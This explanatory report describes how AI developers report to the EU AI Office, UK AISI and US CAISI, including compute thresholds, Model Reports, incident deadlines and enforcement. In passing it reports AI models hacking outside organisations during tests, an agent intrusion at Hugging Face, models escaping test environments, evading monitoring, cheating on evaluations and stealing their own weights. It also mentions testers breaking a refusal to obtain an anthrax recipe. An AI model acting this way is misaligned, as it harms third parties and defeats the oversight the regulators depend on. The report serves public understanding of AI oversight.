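# How AI companies report to the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), and how this fits international agreements

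## The three bodies and the kinds of information they receive

Companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models give information about them to three public bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and can compel them to answer its questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that has no regulatory powers and tests models by agreement with the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and also works by agreement. The information ranges from written risk assessments to hands-on access to unreleased models.

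Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The Act's most demanding class is general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this class. EU law calls the company that makes a model its provider; elsewhere the usual word is developer. Providers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 and use it to show compliance with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

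"Treaty-aligned reporting" is a working term with no legal standing. It means reporting to a national or EU body in a form that also lets the government concerned meet an international commitment. International agreements bind the states that join them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for instance, requires its parties to give effect to it through their own laws or other measures. A company's duty to report comes from domestic law, EU law or its own promise. The AI Act, as an EU regulation, binds companies directly, while an agreement with AISI or CAISI is a promise. A developer that withholds a test result from AISI therefore breaches no treaty, even if the British government then can't share information it had promised to other governments.

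### Origins, size and changes of name

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the AI Act entered into force that August. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Commission saw a need for a dedicated coordinating body at EU level. The founding decision (European Commission, 2024) placed the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan. The Office is therefore part of the Commission's administration, and the Commission imposes the fines that back the Office's requests.

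In a parliamentary answer, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Others work in units for robotics and for regulation and compliance, according to the European Commission's page about the Office. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

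AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff, from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts its funding at £240 million in 2025 and its annual budget at about £66 million. A further £120 million followed in the autumn of 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is unclear how these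 totals overlap, so the annual figure is the safest to compare with the American budget.

The institute opened as the AI *Safety* Institute. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced its present name on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in the department. It gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and was told to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". It would also continue to consider whether the models themselves might pose a danger. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops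 "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change". That seems fair for the testing of dangerous capabilities, but the institute's remit on crime grew, and Kyle's letter limited its work on social harms.

President Biden established the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced its conversion into CAISI and complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed under the guise of national security. Under the new mandate, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and concentrate its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,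 and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign models for back doors and malign influence, and represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task makes common reporting with the AI Office awkward, since the AI Office is a foreign regulator of American technology.

By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's tasks in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The agreements that the center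 announced with developers in May 2026 use the older name, CAISI.

CAISI's place in government has changed more than its mandate. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a similar report from The Information, that three senior CAISI officials were to move there. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings. Others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Results that developers share with CAISI may now quickly reach the president's staff.

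### What developers know and outsiders cannot observe

All three bodies depend on developers because a developer sees its model at stages that nobody else does. It chooses the training data, keeps the intermediate versions, runs the first tests and holds the logs. According to the New York Times article, AISI's researchers test the leading models closely but receive no information about how companies train and build them.

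People use a released model through an interface with the developer's safeguards switched on, so a refusal does little to show whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer. Testers can attack the safeguard to find out. In 2026, AISI's testers sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had declined to list the ingredients for anthrax, until it produced a recipe. Developers can spare evaluators this work by providing versions with reduced safeguards or none, which companies frequently do for CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

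The final result can also mislead when it comes from an AI agent, which carries out many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, which only the full series of steps would reveal. When an agent runs inside a developer's own training or testing, the developer holds the record of those steps. This matters because some of the gravest events of 2026 happened during such runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that models under test hacked outside organisations, including governments. The victim of such an intrusion may notice it but have no way to tell that a model in a test caused it.

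Hiring outside evaluators narrows the gap only as far as the developer allows. The Associated Press points out that the large companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

### Four kinds of information flow

Routine filings are documents that a company must produce without being asked. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office has a legal right to them. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to maintain technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Not all of these documents go to the regulator. The summary is public, and the provider keeps the technical documentation ready. A signatory to the Code of Practice also sends the AI Office a Model Report, which contains its risk assessment and safeguards for one model.

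Access for testing works differently, because evaluators get the model itself and can find things its developer missed. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes how AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its own agreements, some on models that remained unreleased. It also has a role in the separate federal arrangements for pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409. The AI Office can require access, including to source code, when documents are insufficient or when its panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk.

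What a government learns about AI incidents depends on how it defines them. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report a "serious incident", defined as one that causes certain grave harms. US agencies' voluntary practices of 16 October 2026, which include notifying the government, instead use the term "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this is an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage could therefore count as a control incident under the US practices without triggering the AI Act's duty to report. Britain has no mandatory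 scheme for such incidents, though ministers announced in October 2026 that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

The fourth kind of information is answers to official demands, for which the authority chooses the subject and the deadline. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can issue such demands, through requests for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

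The same fact can reach these bodies by several routes, and the company's freedom to withhold it differs by route. For example, if a model learns to evade its monitoring, its developer might describe the behaviour in a Model Report, AISI might find it in a test, and the AI Office might later ask about it.

### The mandates compared

| | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, with Articles 91 to 93 for information, evaluations and corrective measures | No statute; voluntary agreements with developers | Commerce Department mandate; voluntary agreements with developers |
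| Must companies comply? | Yes | No | No |
| Risks covered | Systemic risks; for general-purpose models at large, also documentation and copyright | Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, manipulation of people, loss of control over models | National-security risks, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
| Stage | Documents cover training and testing; supervision continues while the model is on the market | Before and after release | Before and after release |
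| Sanctions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None | None of its own |
| What the public sees | Providers' summaries of training content; the general subject of information requests | Part of the research; the rest goes to certain agencies and companies | Guidance and some assessments of models |

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after those providers' duties took effect (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

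The evidence on whether CAISI still publishes its work is mixed. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of particular systems no longer appeared. But CAISI has continued to issue guidance. The practices on control incidents came out in October, and on 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Neither document addresses Congress's question about the unpublished results.

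AISI's lack of statutory powers for access to models had consequences in the same months. In September 2026, AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to press reports. By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published the following month by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of these powers among ten gaps in the British framework. The committee found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents.

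## What companies must file with the EU AI Office

A provider may have to make its first filing with the AI Office before it starts training the model. The filing duties are in Articles 52, 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Most of the deadlines and detailed content requirements come from the Code of Practice, which applies only to the companies that signed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

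### Notification of a model above the threshold

A provider must notify the Commission when its model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* (text as of 27 July 2026).

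Companies reserve computing capacity for large training runs in advance, so they can usually tell beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate how much computing a model will use before the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model does not yet exist.

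For many language models the estimate takes one multiplication:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes. For each parameter and token, about two of the six operations go into processing the token and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

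Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 15 trillion tokens of text (1.5 × 10^13). The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10% below the 10^25 threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The developer then decides to add synthetic data (text written by a model). It has a model of the same size generate 6 trillion tokens and trains on the best tenth. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this step adds 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The compute for the discarded text counts too, because the developer had to generate all of it to select the best. Training on the 0.6 trillion tokens it keeps adds another 6 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^11 = 3.6 × 10^23. The total is now 1.056 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, and the two-week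 notification period starts when the developer knows it will reach that threshold.

A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One example in the guidelines is a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At half of peak speed, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 10,000 such chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

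The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in either method, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith may be above the threshold. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their use of computing power. The total excludes some computation, such as safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A small model can therefore acquire much of a large one's ability and remain under the threshold. The Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk on other criteria.

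The notification must state the number of operations to two significant figures (for example, 1.1 × 10^25) and explain how the provider reached that figure. A provider may also argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class despite its size, but it must then show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, since a model with good safeguards still poses risks that its provider must manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

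The European Commission strongly advises providers that contest the classification to describe the model's architecture, size, training techniques and expected use of tools. An ordinary notification does not have to include these details, so the Office may know more at this stage about a borderline model than about a leading one.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a July 2025 statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add capability tests or make the classification easier to contest.

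### Documents kept for the Office

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. They must give it to the AI Office on request, and the Office can also request it for a national authority that needs it. Providers must also supply a second set of documents, without waiting for a request, to companies that build products on the model.

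Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on no duties. It becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and then it has to document only its own changes.

The Code offers a standard form for this documentation. Signatories with systemic-risk models also commit to keeping detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must be able to show their key decisions on risk, but may wait to compile them until the Office asks.

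Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission's list of systemic risks covers cyber-attacks, manipulation of people, loss of control over models, harm to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

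The Article names the AI Office as a recipient only in the duty on incidents. It sets no form or date for reporting the results of evaluations and risk assessments. The Code sets both, through a company-wide framework and a report on each model.

### The Safety and Security Framework

A company describes in its Framework how it manages systemic risk across its models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies the Framework's contents. The company defines measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It sets out the safeguards that each tier would require and its criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range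 of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions.

The Framework also covers whether and how governments and other outsiders influence a decision to go ahead with a model. A company that lets AISI's or CAISI's views affect its release decisions would describe that process in the Framework.

The Framework also names who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The study focuses on this measure because it found that this measure most needed clarification. One way to satisfy the Code is to give the monitoring role to a senior executive who has no responsibility for research or products, so that the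 person checking a launch does not also depend on it.

The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, so the earlier deadline applies. If it notifies the Commission on 1 August and releases the model on 1 September, it must approve the Framework by 18 August. Within five business days of approving the Framework, it must give the AI Office the unredacted text.

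Signatories reassess the Framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if they have reason to doubt it. The assessment includes any times the company failed to follow the Framework, and why. The Code of Practice commits signatories to sending the Office the Framework and its updates, but not this assessment, so officials will usually have to ask for it.

The Office also chairs a taskforce, through which it has begun to tell signatories how it interprets the Code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports on a July 2026 meeting about "marginal risk" clauses, under which a company accepts a risk because other available models already pose it. The Office said that companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. It also said that the risk assessment can include data on how people use a released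 model, alongside the tests done before release.

### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company applies the Framework to one model, or to several that cannot be understood separately. It describes how it built the model, what it intends the model to do and refuse, and how the model is being used, including to develop or supervise other models. It also provides the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything.

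The core of the report is a detailed justification for regarding the model's systemic risks as acceptable. The company also has to name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail, which officials can check for later. For example, if a company argues that its model cannot complete a cyber-attack without expert help, a new tool that supplies this help would undermine the argument.

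The evidence comes next. As the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code sets out, a signatory provides:

- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the methods of testing and scoring
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities drawn out as fully as possible
- available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for having used none
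- the safeguards, their known limitations and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The samples let officials read the steps behind a score and notice, for instance, if an agent succeeded by cheating. Five examples won't reveal rare behaviour, but the Office can ask for more.

The company also reports developments with consequences beyond the model. These include training methods that make models much cheaper to improve, and signs that people can no longer easily read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

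The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. A signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must then send an interim report without delay, covering the wider developments and its justification for release. Most of the evaluation results can therefore arrive up to three weeks after the public starts using the model.

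"Placing on the market" includes offering a model for download or through an interface. The European Commission also counts using a model in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others. Purely internal research does not clearly count. The company must still manage the risks of a model it uses only for research, but the Model Report may never become due.

After release, the company updates the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that affects this justification, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, unless nothing material has changed, it will release a more capable model within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The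 company sends each update to the Office within five business days of confirming it.

The Code permits redactions in the Model Report only where national security law requires them. This exception could matter for American companies, which might have to leave classified findings from a US government test out of the copy they send to the AI Office. Companies publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

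### Serious-incident reports

The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished applications. The European Commission extends the definition to any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

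The words "or indirectly" widen the duty considerably. If another company's medical chatbot runs on the model and recommends a dose that kills a patient, the model's provider would normally have to report it. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

The Commission also reads the duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, even if they cause none of the listed harms. Examples are cyber-attacks and the theft of a model's parameters, including by the model itself. This reading comes from the guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI's models was reportable, but that future incidents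 may not be.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
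| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies have more time to report a death than a cyber breach, so the deadlines do not follow the severity of the harm. A likely reason is that infrastructure failures and intrusions can spread while officials wait for a report, and early notice helps most when there is still damage to prevent.

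The reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents could postpone its reports indefinitely. Signatories to the Code therefore commit to searching sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to telling users and other companies how to report an incident.

In its first report, the company gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company also states what it has done, what it recommends the authorities do, and what it does not yet know. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures,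 so the date of the final report depends largely on how quickly the company takes them.

Companies have no deadline for reporting near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. A company includes relevant data on near misses in its report on a related incident. It may also have to update its Model Report if a near miss casts doubt on the justification for releasing the model. The Office may therefore learn of a dangerous escape from a test environment through a revision to a long document, without a separate alert.

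The Commission published a form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, and the Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect the form to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The law firm also doubts that the assurance about wrongdoing will hold in practice. Reporting is risky for a company because it alerts the authority that enforces the Act to a possible failure.

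### Companies inside and outside the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's publication, that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

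Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. The Commission concentrates on whether the company keeps its commitments, and may count them in its favour when setting a fine. UGGC Avocats overstates the effect of signing when it describes it as a route to a presumption of compliance. The guidelines reserve that presumption for companies that meet harmonised European standards, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

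A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duties as one that has. It must notify the European Commission of its models and report serious incidents, and for its other duties it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. In practice, this makes the Code the benchmark even for non-signatories such as Meta. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work.

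The Code's exact reporting periods do not apply to non-signatories. A non-signatory that reports a death on the twelfth day has broken no commitment, and the Commission would have to argue that the delay was undue.

### Older models and the 2026 amendments

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It kept the 2 August 2026 start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, as WSGR Data Advisor explains. The Commission's consolidated text marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in Article 52.

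The Omnibus changed what the AI Office supervises. The draft Christoph described gave the Office exclusive authority over AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. According to Mondaq, the Office now oversees these systems, as well as AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore deals with the Office about both the chatbot and the model.

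Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In a July 2025 statement, the Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market, so all three fall under this transition. Providers do not have to retrain these models if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify any gaps.

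Which models qualify for the 2027 date depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and applies the 2027 date to a model's whole lifecycle. On this reading, a version released in 2026 could qualify if it was developed from a model that was on sale before August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies establish which of their models qualify and document why.

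For newer models, the Office gave signatories some leeway until August 2026, treating those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### Reliance on companies' own statements

Much of what the Office receives is a company's own judgement of its model. The company defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes the justification. It also judges whether an event counts as a serious incident. Christoph warns that the system could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without providing safety information anyone can act on. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, also raises the possibility that the rules will remain largely obligations on paper.

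The Code calls for random samples, which make selective presentation harder, and for reports from outside evaluators, which can contradict the company's account. But the company chooses the evaluators, and under certain conditions it does not have to use any.

Besides collecting documents, the AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks, according to a European Commission FAQ on its enforcement powers. The Office prefers to start with such dialogues and may use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

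In a dialogue, officials can question a weak argument or ask for a missing test, and a company that expects further meetings has reason to take the questions seriously. But the evidence still comes from the company, and the public has little way to judge whether the conversations changed anything. To check a claim independently, the Office needs access to the model and people able to test it.

The Code's chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, said the Office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and start before a major incident forces it to. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

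## How the EU AI Office demands information and checks it

If the AI Office doubts a company's account of its model, it can question the company, demand documents, test the model and order changes, and the Commission can impose a fine. All these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for AI systems, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

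### From dialogue to formal request

The Office still starts with technical compliance dialogues, which involve no legal compulsion. The European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it expected the dialogues to continue and, "if anything, intensify".

The Act also lets the Office open a "structured dialogue" with a company before it requests information, seeks access to a model or asks for a corrective measure. The Office can skip this step in all three cases, so a company cannot insist on it.

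The Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documents the provider must already keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act sets no standard deadline. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

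A formal request exposes a company to fines for misleading answers. For example, a company might write that outside experts tested its model for a month when they had only two days. The Commission could fine the company for that reply even if the testing itself satisfied the Act, but the Commission would have to show that the company misled it intentionally or negligently.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple" request

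According to Mätzler, the Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because the Act elsewhere uses "simple request" for a request that a company is free to ignore.

That rule concerns AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. The 2026 amendments gave the Office new powers over these systems, which it can exercise "by simple request or by decision". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, a simple request must state that the company need not reply, but that any reply must be correct. A decision must mention the company's right to challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice.

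Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and the European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine.

| Type of request | Must the company reply? | Can the Commission fine silence? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a general-purpose model (Article 91) | Yes | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
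| About an AI system, by simple request (Article 75a) | No | No | €7.5 million or 1%, for an incorrect or misleading reply |
| About an AI system, by decision (Article 75a) | Yes | Article 75a mentions only incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; silence arguably counts as incomplete | €7.5 million or 1% |

The August requests went to providers of general-purpose models and concerned their duties as providers, so the companies had to answer despite the title. Pisonero Hernández quotes Commissioner Virkkunen as saying beforehand that, from August, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory". A company that did not answer might argue that the title misled it, which could matter in deciding whether it was negligent.

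### The first requests, August 2026

The best-supported date for the first requests is 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both give this date. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the requests.

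The Commission has confirmed the requests, but press accounts of its statements don't give the date it sent them. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post on enforcement, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August and quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the requests went to more than 30 AI companies and covered two main areas, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Mondaq applies the figure of 30 to only one of these areas, training data and copyright. Regnier's wording suggests a total for both, so it is uncertain how many companies received requests in each area.

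The companies asked about training data had neither published a summary of it nor taken part in the Office's informal dialogues, according to Mondaq. The Commission told them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Authors and publishers need the summaries to find out whether a company may have used their work.

Many of the largest developers also failed to publish summaries. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They assessed five summaries from other developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. They argued that well-funded companies could write adequate summaries, since small open-source teams had done so. Some of the large companies' older models may fall under the transition period that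 lasts until August 2027, but their newer models do not.

The other requests concerned safety and security, independent evaluation, and monitoring models after release. Wright cites reports that the Office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for cyber risks, what stops their models from taking unauthorized actions, and what they do when a model breaks containment.

The Commission at first refused to name the recipients of its binding requests. On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission was still reviewing the replies two days later. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request does not by itself establish a breach. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions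 about their safety incidents.

### Testing the model

The Office can check a company's written answers by evaluating the model itself or having independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level. The second ground does not require an earlier request for information, so the Office could go straight to testing after a grave incident, though it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

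The rules on access are broad. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission requests access by a decision that specifies the technical means, the components and the deadline. It can ask for:

- the model's source code and its weights (another word for its parameters)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
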